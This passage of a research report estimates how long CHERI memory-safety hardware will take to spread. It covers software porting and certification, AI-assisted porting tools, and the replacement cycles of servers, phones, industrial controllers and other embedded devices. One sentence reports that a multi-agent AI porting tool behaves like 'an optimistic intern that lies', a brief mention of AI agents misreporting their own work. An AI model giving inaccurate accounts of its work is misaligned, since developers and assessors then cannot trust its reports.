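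Maintaining separate CHERI copies of software is a further burden. CheriBSD's summer 2026 release is based on FreeBSD as of May 2025. When the desktop team moved part of the Qt interface library from version 5.10 to 5.15, the original developers had changed so much of the code that the team almost had to start the port again. The lasting remedy is for the main projects to accept and maintain the CHERI changes. Anderson, Clarke and colleagues, in *[RFC] Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*, have proposed this for the LLVM compiler, which has begun to merge some of the groundwork.

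Five years is probably enough to finish a usable Linux server system, if the funding continues. But Randal and colleagues expect that the changes won't be accepted into the main Linux kernel and the popular distributions until the hardware is widely available. That part of the work therefore can't finish before the chips ship, and it could take a year or two after the first servers go on sale. Whether and when Windows, iOS and other closed systems are adapted depends entirely on their owners.

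Small devices are simpler because the manufacturer normally builds the operating system and application together. CHERIoT has its own operating system, designed for capabilities from the start. Developers can also use Zephyr, a widely used operating system for small devices. *CHERI-Zephyr* (Jackson, 2026) describes a pure-capability version of it. For a new device with little old code, recompilation should add months at most. A manufacturer with twenty years of existing code has a harder task, especially if some of it came from other companies.

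### Software that nobody can rebuild

Recompiling requires source code, which the owner of a system often doesn't have. The desktop study left out Zoom and Skype for this reason. Only the supplier of a closed program can rebuild it, and the supplier may prefer to wait until enough customers have CHERI machines, or to offer the new version only with new equipment. A closed library is a bigger problem because it also delays the programs that depend on it. A device maker with the full source of its own application might still be unable to rebuild the whole system if a chip vendor supplies the radio software only in compiled form.

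If the supplier has gone out of business or lost the source code, it may be impossible to rebuild the program. Developers also need the build instructions and a compiler that accepts the code. One defence team found that a component would not build with the CHERI tools because it referred to an old C++ compatibility library. Code written for a discontinued compiler could be much harder to build. It is hard to say how common these problems are, but the risk is greatest in equipment that stays in service for decades, which Faily describes as normal in defence.

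The owner of such a program can run it unprotected on the new chip, confine it to a limited region of memory, or replace it. Confinement can limit the damage to the rest of the system, but it does not stop an attacker from taking over the program. The device does not count towards the protected share until the owner replaces the program.

### Testing and certification

Owners of safety-certified software may hesitate to rebuild it even when they have the source, because certification rests on evidence about a particular program running on particular hardware. Recompiling for CHERI changes the compiler, the layout of data in memory and the timing, even if no programmer edits a line. It also adds a new kind of fault, the capability exception. One defence team pointed out that an unexpected operating condition could trigger this exception in service, so engineers would have to design a safe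 recovery carefully.

Faily gives the example of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Assessors expect requirements, architectural models and test plans, which the open-source components that CHERI relies on don't have. Lindsay and Shaw answer that AdaCore and Wind River, two established suppliers to aerospace and defence, have invested heavily in bringing their tools and operating systems to CHERI. Their work could supply the missing documents, but the manufacturer would still have to test and certify its own application.

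There appears to be no public figure for how long certification takes after a CHERI rebuild. The extra time depends on what the manufacturer would otherwise have done. A new product with a new processor needs fresh certification anyway, so CHERI adds only the work on the unfamiliar compiler and the new faults. CHERI adds the most time for a manufacturer that could otherwise keep its old compiled program and reuse much of the old evidence. Such a manufacturer has good reason to buy the CHERI chip and run the old program on it without recompiling it.

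### Can AI shorten the work?

AI can already do much of the code editing. *CHERI-PIT* (Musliner, 2026) describes a tool that the American research company SIFT built with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The first version uses language models in a controlled sequence of steps, guided by 36 small porting examples. In March 2026 Musliner reported that the tool was 80–100% successful at porting large applications, including the nginx web server, the PostgreSQL database, the Python interpreter, the ArduPilot drone software and NASA's core flight software. It reduced thousands of compiler warnings to dozens or none, in minutes to hours and at almost no cost.

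A second version uses several AI agents and is better at changes that span many files, but it is less reliable. Musliner compares it to "an optimistic intern that lies". Coding models have improved since March, so current tools can probably do better.

These results are impressive, but Musliner does not define success or report how the ported programs performed in tests. Compiler warnings are a weak measure because some of the worst faults produce none, including one that the desktop team repeatedly encountered. When a program enlarges a block of memory, the system may move the block, and some old programs then update their pointers by adding the distance it moved. On CHERI, the resulting pointer has the new address but the old bounds, so the program crashes when it uses the pointer, perhaps much later. Developers had already ported nginx and PostgreSQL by hand, and the models may have seen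 that work in training, so obscure industrial code would be a harder test.

A port can need few edits but a lot of testing. The developers who ported Ruby changed only 464 lines, and the interpreter passed 1,979 of the 1,987 tests in one suite. In the largest suite, it passed 26,736 of 31,165, which leaves more than 4,000 tests to investigate. The developers had not yet ported the part that compiles code while a program runs, or the part that calls outside libraries. AI agents can also help with such failures, and for open-source software with good tests they could reduce months of work to days. But old control software may have few automated tests, and some faults appear only when it runs with the real machinery.

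The organisational work is also large. Google made 38,156 code changes when it added Arm processors alongside its existing x86 ones, according to *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025). Google controls its own source code, and that move did not change the size of a pointer. A company with less control over its software would also have to chase suppliers, schedule trials and plan how to restore the old version if the new one failed.

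AI shortens the total time much less for certified systems. Suppose, for illustration, that one engineer needs a month to edit a controller's code, and that testing and certification take two years. A tool that did the editing in an hour would reduce the total from 25 months to 24. To save more, AI would have to produce test evidence that independent assessors accept, and Musliner's results do not cover that.

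## How quickly are servers and phones replaced?

Owners replace servers and phones sooner than almost any other equipment that CHERI could protect. A server probably stays in use for six or seven years on average, and a phone for about five across all its owners. The first capability versions of both are unlikely to go on sale before the end of 2031. An average phone sold just before then would stay in use until about the end of 2036, and an average server until 2037 or 2038. Manufacturers will also keep selling ordinary models for some years after the first capability models appear.

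These service lives are estimates, because nobody keeps a register of scrapped servers or phones. The best evidence comes from company accounts and sales figures, which don't measure service life directly.

### What the cloud companies report

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta buy servers in enormous numbers, and their annual reports state how long they expect the machines to be useful. The estimate affects their profits because a company pays for a server when it buys it but deducts the cost from its profits over the server's expected life (depreciation). *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of $1 billion of servers, which reduces profit by about $167 million a year over six years or $200 million a year over five.

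The table gives the lives in the latest annual reports. Alphabet's figure comes from Sean's summary.

| Company | Stated life of servers | Latest change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Some servers cut from 6 years to 5, January 2025 | Faster pace of technology, particularly in AI |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None in the report for 2025 | None |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | Raised from 4 years to 6, July 2022 | More efficient operation through software, and advances in technology |
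| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most servers raised to 5.5 years, January 2025 | An assessment of useful lives |

Microsoft made the largest change. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* quotes Microsoft's explanation that investment in software had made the equipment more efficient to operate. Companies have less reason to replace old servers if better software lets them get more work from those servers.

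On 1 January 2025, Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, and Meta lengthened its estimate, which had been four to five years. Amazon had raised its estimate from five years to six only a year earlier. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* attributes the cut to the faster development of technology, particularly AI and machine learning. In the passage that Hudson Labs quotes from Meta's report, Meta mentions an assessment but not its findings.

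According to Sean, Amazon's change reduced its 2025 net income by $1.0 billion, while Meta's increased its net income by $2.59 billion. A company that wants to report higher profits has a reason to estimate a long server life. Amazon's shorter estimate lowered its profits, which makes the estimate more believable, at least for the servers it covers.

### Why an accounting life is not a service life

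A server can keep working after its owner has finished depreciating it. Suppose a company bought one for $12,000 in January 2020 and spread the cost over six years. By January 2026 the server is worth nothing on the company's books, but it may still run as well as before. The company now pays only for its electricity, space and maintenance, so it makes sense to keep the server until a new one could do the same work for much less.

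Amazon keeps some equipment in use after fully depreciating it. Its $534 billion of property and equipment, measured at original cost, includes such assets, but Amazon (2026) doesn't give their total cost or the portion that is servers. The accounts therefore don't show how long equipment usually stays in use after that point.

A company can also change the accounting life of its equipment without changing the equipment itself. In July 2022, Microsoft added two years to the expected life of servers it was already using. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that Microsoft raised the expected life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25 at the start of its 2027 financial year. This larger increase does not apply to the servers inside.

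The error can also go the other way, because a company may scrap a server early if a newer model is much better. It must then write off the remaining cost. In Sean's $1 billion example, retiring the servers after four of their six years would leave $333 million to write off. A cloud company that replaced its ordinary servers early with capability servers would face the same kind of loss.

Six years is a reasonable central estimate for how long the cloud companies keep their servers. Five is a sensible low estimate because Amazon already depreciates some servers over that period. A high estimate of eight years is harder to justify from the companies' accounts, but it would allow for two years of use after a server has fully depreciated over six.

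### What the AI building boom replaces

The cloud companies are buying equipment so quickly that much of what they own is new. Microsoft held $215.9 billion of servers, network equipment and software at original cost in June 2026, up 63% from $132.8 billion a year earlier. During 2025, Amazon's servers and networking equipment rose by 52% to $172.5 billion, and Meta's servers and network assets rose by 43% to $98.0 billion. At the end of those periods, at least 30% of each company's equipment, by cost, was less than a year old.

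Microsoft's accounts suggest that most of this is expansion. Microsoft recorded $34.3 billion of depreciation in the year to June 2026, but the running total of depreciation on the physical assets it still held rose by only $25.0 billion. The difference, roughly $9 billion, should mostly be depreciation on assets it had scrapped, sold or written off. The total original cost of the assets it held rose by $133 billion over the same year. The calculation is rough and includes buildings and furniture, but Microsoft clearly added more than ten times as much as it removed.

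Cost is also a poor guide to the number of machines, because AI servers are far more expensive than ordinary ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary servers that cost $10,000 each, and it buys 25 AI servers at $400,000 each (invented prices). The value of its equipment doubles from $10 million to $20 million, but it has only 2.5% more servers, and all 1,000 old ones are still running.

The four companies' published spending totals don't separate accelerators, the chips that do most AI computation, from the general-purpose processors that run websites, databases and payment systems. The totals also include spending on things other than these chips. At the end of 2025, servers and network equipment made up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure assets, according to edgar.tools (2026), and most of the rest was data centre land and buildings.

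There is some evidence that use of general-purpose servers is growing too. Amazon reports that use of Graviton5, its latest general-purpose processor, is growing nearly twice as fast as use of Graviton4 did, and that 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of its server rental service use Graviton. These figures come from the seller, and they don't show whether the new processors replaced old servers or were added alongside them. Amazon says that Graviton5 computes up to 25% faster than Graviton4, which gives customers a reason to switch, but probably not an urgent one.

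An AI server normally contains a general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and feeds data to the accelerators. A capability version of that processor could protect the operating system, but it would not check the programs running on the accelerators, which would need capability hardware of their own.

Servers bought in 2026, during the boom, and kept for six years will be due for replacement in 2032, just after the earliest likely date for a capability server. Few models will have the feature by then, so owners will probably replace most of these servers with ordinary ones and keep those until about 2038. If capability servers were already common in 2032, these replacements would protect a large part of the cloud within a year or two. A delay of two or three years in the chips could therefore delay protection for some owners by a full six years.

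### Servers that companies and public bodies own

Many hospitals, utilities and government departments run at least some of their services on their own servers, which they usually keep longer than cloud companies do. Part of the reason is that a new server saves little on electricity compared with its price. An old server that draws 500 watts around the clock uses about $660 of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A $10,000 replacement that used half as much would take about 30 years to pay for itself in electricity savings.

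But if one new 500-watt server can do the work of four old ones, it saves nearly $2,000 a year and pays for itself in about five years. A cloud company with huge numbers of similar servers can combine work this way all the time. A hospital with 20 servers running 15 different systems has fewer opportunities, and each move risks disrupting a service.

Old software also keeps old servers in use. A supplier may have approved a hospital's medical records system only for a particular operating system, and the hospital may have no budget for a new version. Microsoft supports each main release of Windows Server for about ten years, so an owner who installs a new release on a new server can receive security updates for most of a decade without replacing either. Some owners keep using them after the updates stop.

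Other owners replace their servers early by moving to the cloud. The cloud company then decides when to replace the hardware, and a customer whose old servers might have lasted another five years could be running on new ones within weeks. The move brings capability protection only if the cloud company has capability servers by then and someone has rebuilt the customer's software to run on them.

A plausible estimate is that companies and public bodies keep their own servers for about seven years, with a range of five to ten. A well-funded organisation might replace servers after five years, when their warranties and maintenance contracts end, while an owner who keeps the hardware as long as its original operating system receives updates might wait ten. This range is less certain than the one for cloud servers because it is based on owners' incentives and software support periods, without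 even an accounting life for comparison.

### One phone, two owners

Surveys and market reports often describe how long people keep a phone before buying another. The phone's service life is longer than that if someone else uses it afterwards.

Suppose Anna buys an ordinary phone at the end of 2031, keeps it for three years and sells it to Ben, who also keeps it for three years. Both have a replacement interval of three years, but the phone has a service life of six. Anna could buy a capability phone at the end of 2034, while Ben would use the old one until the end of 2037. If he then bought Anna's capability phone, he would get capability protection three years after she did.

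The same difference affects a whole population. Imagine 600 people who each change phones every three years. Half always buy new, and the other half buy the phones that the first half give up. Every year 200 people change phones, but only 100 of them buy new ones, so replacing all 600 phones takes six years. Mistaking the three-year interval for the service life would give an estimate of three years.

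Some phones break or end up in a drawer instead of finding a second owner, and so leave the installed base. If half of all phones had a second owner and each owner kept the phone for three years, the average service life would be 4.5 years. Trade-in schemes, gifts within families and exports of used phones all raise the average. Even modest reuse makes the average service life a year or two longer than the replacement interval.

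Sales figures offer a check on this. Dividing the number of phones in use by annual sales gives the average service life, if both are fairly steady. Manufacturers shipped 1.27 billion smartphones in 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Gangwar, 2026). The number in use is less certain, partly because some people have two phones and some phones carry two subscriptions. Five billion would imply an average life of 3.9 years, six billion 4.7 years and seven billion 5.5 years. Five years is therefore a reasonable central estimate.

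Some phones also last much longer than the average. If the average life is five years, many phones will be out of use after three, and some will still be in use after eight, often by people who cannot easily afford a new one.

Makers' update promises give some idea of how long a phone can remain safe to use. Google and Samsung promise seven years of updates for their recent flagship phones. That covers Anna and Ben's six years, as long as Anna buys the phone within a year of its release. Makers often promise fewer years of updates for cheaper phones. If updates ended four years after Anna bought the phone, Ben would spend the last two of his three years without fixes for newly discovered flaws.

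Longer support with updates makes an ordinary phone safer, but it also gives people more reason to keep or resell it, so it may slow the spread of capability phones among those in use. Seven years is a sensible high figure for a phone's service life, and the average would reach it only with a large second-hand market.

### How the memory shortage slows replacement

AI data centres are now buying so many memory chips that phone and computer makers face shortages and high prices. Gangwar reports IDC's estimate that supply agreements and AI orders have taken about half of the available capacity for the two main types of memory. The average price of one type rose by 47% and the other by 63% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

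Global smartphone shipments fell 22% year on year to 255.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, the steepest fall IDC has recorded (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). IDC analyst Francisco Jeronimo says many buyers are keeping their current devices longer as higher prices reach the shops.

The table shows IDC's December forecast for the full years. The figures for 2025 PCs and for average phone prices before 2027 were calculated from the percentage changes in that forecast.

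| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Change from the year before | | Down 14% | Down 12.6% |
| Average smartphone price | About $455 | About $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | About 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |
| Change from the year before | | Down 13.9% | Down 11.2% |

The average phone would therefore cost 50% more in 2027 than in 2025. Part of the rise comes from fewer cheap phones being sold. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. People who would have bought those phones would have to pay more, buy second-hand or keep the phone they have.

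Forecasts of phone shipments change quickly. In August, IDC (2026) expected shipments to fall by 27.2% in the second half of 2026. The third quarter turned out somewhat better than that, but IDC's December forecast for 2027 was 72 million phones lower than its August one.

The effect on turnover is simple to calculate if the number of phones in use stays the same and each new phone replaces an old one. If 1,000 phones last five years on average, owners replace 200 of them in a normal year. If sales fall by 14%, owners replace only 172 and keep the other 28 for longer. At that rate, replacing all 1,000 would take 5.8 years instead of five, or 16% longer.

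A single bad year causes a much shorter delay. The 28 missing replacements equal 14% of a normal year's sales, so if sales returned to normal in the second year, turnover would be only about seven weeks behind.

The forecast decline lasts longer than that. TechSpot reports that IDC expects phone shipments to recover by only 3.1% in 2028, to about 983 million. Compared with steady sales at the 2025 level, manufacturers would ship about 177 million fewer phones in 2026, 314 million fewer in 2027 and 284 million fewer in 2028. The total shortfall, roughly 775 million phones, equals about seven months of sales at the 2025 rate. The delay in replacing phones would be shorter if some of the missing buyers no longer wanted a phone or a spare one, because the number in use would then shrink.

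Almost none of this delay would directly postpone purchases of capability phones, because by DSIT's lead times no capability phones would ship before the end of 2031. A buyer who puts off a purchase from 2027 to 2029 will still get an ordinary phone. A few people might delay long enough to buy a capability phone instead.

High prices would delay replacement much more if they lasted into the 2030s. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028 but says manufacturers increasingly see the change in their costs as permanent. If annual sales stayed at the 2027 level and the number of phones in use did not change, the average service life would rise from five years to more than six and a half, which is close to the high estimate.

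CHERI's longer pointers and its tags take up extra memory, so expensive memory also makes it a little harder to sell. A phone maker that is already cutting memory to hold its prices down is less able to add such a feature.

The shortage affects manufacturers unequally. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027, to 247 million, and Android shipments to fall by 15.8%. Apple is one of the companies best placed to release capability phones first, and if it did, its customers would probably replace their phones at close to the normal rate. But iPhones would make up only about a quarter of phones shipped in 2027, and many owners of cheaper Android phones would have to wait for other manufacturers to release capability phones.

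The memory shortage should delay the replacement of servers less than that of phones, because IDC expects memory makers to give AI and server customers priority when new capacity opens. The largest buyers also appear to be working hard to secure supplies. Microsoft's accounts show that the money owed to it from arrangements to help purchase server components rose from $8.2 billion to $27.8 billion in a year. A local council buying a dozen servers has no such influence, and it can often postpone the purchase for a year. The shortage is therefore likely to widen the gap between how quickly cloud servers are replaced and how quickly smaller organisations replace their own.

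### Low, central and high service lives

The estimates below are for how long the average machine of each kind lasts, from first use to final retirement. They assume that sales recover before capability hardware arrives. If sales don't recover by then, the high figure for phones would be a better central estimate.

| Equipment | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud servers | 5 years | 6 years | 8 years | Amazon's stated life for some servers; the six years that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft use at the upper end; two further years of use after full depreciation |
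| Company and public-sector servers | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years | Judgement from owners' costs, with the high figure set by the support period for Windows Server |
| Phones, counting all owners | 4 years | 5 years | 7 years | IDC's 2025 shipments, as Gangwar reports them, with five or six billion phones in use; the high figure matches the longest common update promises |

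## How long do industrial controllers and other embedded devices stay in service?

An industrial controller probably stays in service for about 15 years on average, more than twice as long as a server, and some have run for about 30. Cars last about 18 years, smart meters about 15 and hospital equipment about ten. Router lifetimes are closer to those of phones and servers. Capability chips will probably reach some embedded devices (computers built into equipment that does some other job) before they reach servers and phones, but embedded devices are replaced so slowly that protecting the ones in use could still take longer.

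### What a controller does

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs machinery such as pumps, valves and motors. Staff watch the plant and change its settings from other computers, but the PLC controls the machinery from moment to moment. According to *PLC-BinX* (2026), most PLCs repeat a cycle of reading the sensors, running the control program and then sending commands to the machinery.

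Suppose a water works wants to keep the water in a tank between two and four metres deep. If the PLC reads a level of 1.9 metres, which is below the lower limit, its program closes a relay that starts the pump. The PLC keeps checking the level and stops the pump when the water reaches four metres. An attacker who changed the upper limit to six metres could flood the site.

Electricity substations use similar computers. A protective relay measures the current on a line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. A remote terminal unit (RTU) collects readings at an unstaffed site and carries out commands from a control room. The industry calls all such equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office IT.

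### Why plants keep old controllers

A 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards agency, gives a typical lifetime of 10 to 15 years for OT, "and sometimes longer", against three to five years for IT. Both ranges look like rules of thumb, and the IT range is shorter than the six or seven years that servers probably last. In a 2026 brochure for its ICENI chip, SCI Semiconductor puts the life of a PLC at 15 to 30 years. SCI gives no source, and a high estimate helps it sell the chip.

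Plants keep old controllers mainly because they still work. A phone seems slower as its apps grow, but a programmable logic controller (PLC) can run much the same program for its whole life. At a water plant, for example, a faster processor would not increase the amount of water pumped.

Replacing a controller usually means stopping the process it controls. NIST notes that owners often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead and do exhaustive testing first. A plant with 40 controllers that stops for maintenance once a year and can change four each time would need ten years to replace them all, even if it could afford to buy all 40 at once. For equipment at remote pumping stations and substations, someone also has to travel to each site.

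Engineers must then show that the new controller does what the old one did. They have to convert the program, check that every wire reaches the right input or output, and test the alarms and emergency shutdowns. A capability controller would also need its software rebuilt, which can require recertification. The owner also depends heavily on the original vendor. NIST says that service support for OT sometimes comes from only one company. An owner who installs another company's security product without the vendor's approval can lose that support.

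Replacing a broken controller doesn't necessarily bring in new technology. Many plants keep spare controllers, so an engineer can fit an identical unit, load the saved program and restart the process. An owner who extends a plant also has good reason to buy more of the model the staff already know. NIST observes that owners improve, expand or update existing OT systems much more often than they design new ones.

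### How long makers sell the same model

Siemens and Rockwell Automation, two of the largest makers of PLCs, publish policies on how they retire products. Under *Product Lifecycle States* (2009), Siemens normally announces a product's phase-out about a year before it stops selling new units. It commits to supplying spare parts for ten years from the announcement, and says these parts come mainly from repairing defective units. Rockwell Automation's *Product Lifecycle Status* defines four stages, from "Active" to "Discontinued", but sets no duration for any of them.

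The dates for individual products are more informative than the policies. Bień (2023), in *Rozpoczęcie fazy wycofywania systemów z rodziny SIMATIC S7-300/ET200M z oferty handlowej*, a letter to Siemens customers in Poland, gives the dates for the S7-300 controller. Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1200* gives them for the first generation of a smaller model, and Bowser (2016), in *The PLC-5*, gives them for Rockwell's PLC-5.

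| Controller | First sold | Last sold new | Years on sale | Spare parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens S7-300 | 1994, when the S7 range began | October 2025 | About 31 | Until October 2033 |
| Siemens S7-1200, first generation | 2009 | October 2027 | About 18 | Until about 2036 |
| Rockwell PLC-5 | 1986 | June 2017 | About 31 | Increasingly scarce |

Plants often keep controllers after the maker has stopped selling them. Bowser wrote in 2016 that many plants had seen no need to replace Rockwell's PLC-5 since installing it. Rockwell Automation's *PLC-5 Migration* still describes the PLC-5's installed base as among the largest of any control platform, although engineers who know the system are becoming scarce. SMC Electric (2025), a distributor, told customers they could buy new licences for the PLC-5's programming software until the end of 2025, more than eight years after Rockwell stopped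 selling the controller.

Siemens stopped supplying spare parts and repairs for its S5 controllers in September 2020, 26 years after launching their successor. *The end of an era for automation* (Siemens, 2020) says that many S5 controllers were still in use, including at Heinz's food plant in Wigan. An engineer whose firm installs control systems expected to keep finding forgotten units for years.

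These surviving controllers show how long one can last, but the average must be lower because articles don't cover the units that plants have scrapped. The sales dates give a rough upper estimate for the average. A plant that bought an S7-300 in late 2009, halfway through its time on sale, and kept it until Siemens stopped supplying spares would use it for about 24 years.

Industrial PCs, which often run the screens that operators use, are supported for less time. Siemens' *Spare Parts Supply Details* (2025) lists spare parts as available for only two to five years after the phase-out announcement. Plants therefore have more reason to replace these PCs early, but a capability version would need the larger kind of capability processor, which nobody sells yet.

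### Old controllers on the internet

Internet scans give some direct evidence of old controllers still in use. In *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to look for equipment that used any of 15 common industrial protocols. They found 68,243 devices, including some decoys set up by security researchers.

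About 1,200 of the devices were Rockwell MicroLogix 1400 controllers with a flaw disclosed in January 2018. The flaw is a stack buffer overflow, a kind of bug that capability hardware is designed to stop, and it may let an attacker run their own code. The controllers' owners had gone more than seven years without installing the available fix. Nearly 200 controllers also lacked a fix from July 2021 for another buffer overflow. Rodda and Mavroudis suggest that owners fear updates will interrupt their operations, and that some may not know their equipment is exposed.

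Forescout (2026), a security company, found 4,407 Rockwell controllers on the internet in August 2026. Half of them were MicroLogix 1400s and 349 were MicroLogix 1100s. Rockwell discontinued the 1100 in April 2022, so Forescout expects no more security fixes for it. According to the distributor HESCO's *Why Now Is the Smart Time to Migrate from MicroLogix to Micro800*, the 1400 is the only MicroLogix controller that Rockwell has not discontinued.

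The number of controllers exposed to the internet is falling, but this is weak evidence that owners are replacing them. Forescout's count fell 47% between March 2020 and June 2026. *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026), by the scanning company Censys, reports 5,219 Rockwell devices on 7 April. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) reports 4,148 on 30 July. Owners are unlikely to have replaced a fifth of their controllers in less than four months, so they probably disconnected most of the missing ones from the internet after official warnings and kept using them. Counts also vary with the method. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) cites published figures from roughly 1,512 to 4,148 US devices.

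Attackers have already used this exposure. On 30 July 2026, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents at water utilities in at least seven US states. The attackers reached MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers over the internet and changed their addresses and passwords, so staff could no longer monitor or control some equipment. The effects included flooding and loss of water pressure.

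Capability hardware would probably not have prevented these attacks. Forescout found no confirmed use of a software flaw, and the reported damage required only access to controllers with weak or missing password protection. But 19 of the 22 exposed controllers that Forescout examined in the affected cities ran software with the 2018 buffer overflow. An attacker could exploit that flaw only if a particular communication service was switched on, and Forescout could not confirm that it was.

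Controllers on the open internet are not a fair sample of all controllers, since an owner who leaves one exposed may also neglect its updates. But controllers on closed networks may be just as old. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that old controllers often remain in service after vendor support ends, so their known flaws are never fixed.

### Cars, meters, medical devices and routers

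**Cars** have the longest average life of the devices considered here. The market research firm S&P Global Mobility put the average age of cars and light trucks on US roads at 12.8 years in 2025. Most of those vehicles have years left, so their average life is longer. Dividing the approximately 290 million vehicles in use by about 16 million sales a year gives an average life of 18 years. The same calculation for the European Union, with about 250 million cars and just under 11 million sales a year, gives 23 years. That is probably too high because European sales have been weak since 2020.

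A modern car contains dozens of small computers from many suppliers. The carmaker can update some of them over the mobile network, but others require a visit to a dealer, and an owner may stop visiting dealers once the warranty ends. Cars are exposed to attack mainly through their mobile connections and Bluetooth. An old car can become less exposed when a mobile company closes the network its modem uses, but the owner also loses the connected services and any updates sent over that network.

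**Smart meters** belong to electricity and gas companies, which usually install them in large programmes and plan to keep them for 15 to 20 years. Enel, Italy's largest electricity company, installed about 30 million of its first smart meters between 2001 and 2006 and began replacing them in 2017. As with cloud servers, a short delay in the chips could delay protection by a full replacement cycle. A company that starts its programme a year before meters with capability chips arrive may keep millions of ordinary ones for another 15 years.

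Utilities can usually update meters remotely, which makes them much easier to maintain than cars. Most meters communicate over networks that outsiders can't easily reach. But the same flaw may exist in millions of identical meters, and some models can disconnect a customer's supply on command.

**Medical devices** vary more. A hospital may keep an infusion pump or a scanner for about ten years, or for 15 if money is short and the maker can still repair it. Normally only the maker can change the software, because the maker must show that the device remains safe. The hospital then has to find the device, take it out of use and install the update. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-capable devices to submit a plan for fixing security flaws, but the requirement did not apply to devices already in hospitals. Most hospital devices are on an internal network, so an attacker usually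 has to break into another computer first.

**Routers** have shorter service lives but are the most directly exposed, because they connect private networks to the internet. Households probably keep a router for about five years. An internet provider that owns its customers' routers can update them remotely and replace them all as part of a new service, but a router bought in a shop may stay in use until it breaks. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were taking over old routers that no longer received updates.

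Businesses tend to keep network equipment somewhat longer. Cisco, a large maker, generally supports its hardware for five years after sales end. If a model is on sale for five years, a company that buys it halfway through would have about seven and a half years of support. Attackers have good reason to target this equipment, and Forescout's *2026 Riskiest Connected Devices Report* (2026) ranks it above endpoints, such as office computers, in overall risk.

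| Equipment | Who updates it | Usual route for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial controllers | The maker writes the update, and plant engineers install it during a planned stop | The plant's network, or a modem connected to the internet |
| Cars | The carmaker, remotely or through a dealer | Phone network or Bluetooth |
| Smart meters | The utility, remotely | The utility's systems, or a meter the attacker can touch |
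| Medical devices | The maker, with the hospital's help | The hospital's internal network |
| Routers | The maker, internet provider or owner | Directly from the internet |

### The design freeze

Ordinary controllers will still be sold after the first capability controller comes out. A maker chooses a processor early in the design of a product, then writes and tests software for it. Changing the processor later would mean repeating much of the testing, and customers want new units to match the ones they already have, so the maker may sell the same design for ten years or more after launch.

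Siemens' own products provide a precedent. Rodda and Mavroudis describe how, in 2014, Siemens introduced a more secure way for its controllers to communicate, with encryption and authentication. The S7-1500 and newer versions of the S7-1200 could use it, but the older S7-300 could not. Siemens still sold new S7-300s for about 11 more years, until October 2025. If plants keep the last of them for 15 years, some will still be in use in 2040.

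The same thing could happen with capability hardware, as the following example shows. All the dates in the example are invented, including the date of the first capability controller.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | A maker chooses an ordinary processor for a new controller |
| 2026 | The controller goes on sale |
| 2031 | A competitor sells the first capability controller |
| 2035 | The maker announces that it will phase out the ordinary controller |
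| 2036 | The maker sells the last new unit |
| 2037 | A water company installs that unit after keeping it in a store for a year |
| 2045 | The maker stops supplying spare parts |
| 2052 | The water company retires the unit after 15 years of use |

The first capability controller goes on sale six years before the last ordinary controller in this example enters service and 21 years before that controller is retired. The water company could have bought a capability controller in 2037, but it followed normal practice and used an ordinary one that was already in stock and matched the rest of its equipment.

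Assuming ten years on sale is also cautious, since Siemens will have sold the first-generation S7-1200 for 18 years. Siemens has already launched the second generation, which it says meets an industrial security standard. The new model almost certainly uses an ordinary processor, because no capability chip was in volume production when Siemens designed it. If Siemens sold it until the early 2040s and plants kept the last units for 15 years, some would run until the late 2050s.

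A maker can sometimes change a product's processor without changing its name, and Siemens may have done this during the S7-1200's long run. This could bring capability hardware to market sooner than a new product would, but it would take longer than a switch between two ordinary chips of the same type because the software would have to be rebuilt.

Cars have a similar delay. If a carmaker chose the electronics in 2023, launched the car in 2026 and sold it until 2033, an average car sold that final year would stay on the road until 2051. A phone maker, by contrast, can put a new processor in next year's model.

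### Changing the computer and keeping the machine

Owners can sometimes replace the processor before the whole machine wears out. Many larger PLCs consist of separate modules on a rail or in a rack. One module contains the processor, and others connect to the sensors and machinery. If the maker offered a compatible capability processor, a plant could replace that module and keep the rest, including most of the wiring.

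Software tools can make the change easier. Siemens supplies one that assesses a program written for the first-generation S7-1200 and automatically transfers its components to the second generation. The maker of a capability controller could supply a similar tool. The maker would also rebuild the controller's internal software, so the plant's engineers would mainly have to test the converted control program.

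Siemens Energy's *PCS7 I/O upgrade* (2026) shows why even a partial upgrade can take a lot of work. It describes replacing the modules that connect a plant's wiring to its control system while the plant itself stays in place. The newer modules use different terminals, so engineers have to change the mounting rail and reconnect the wires. They must first check that the cabinet has enough room and that the wires will reach. Siemens Energy recommends testing each connection afterwards. Changing only the processor module would avoid much of this work if the new processor were compatible with the old modules.

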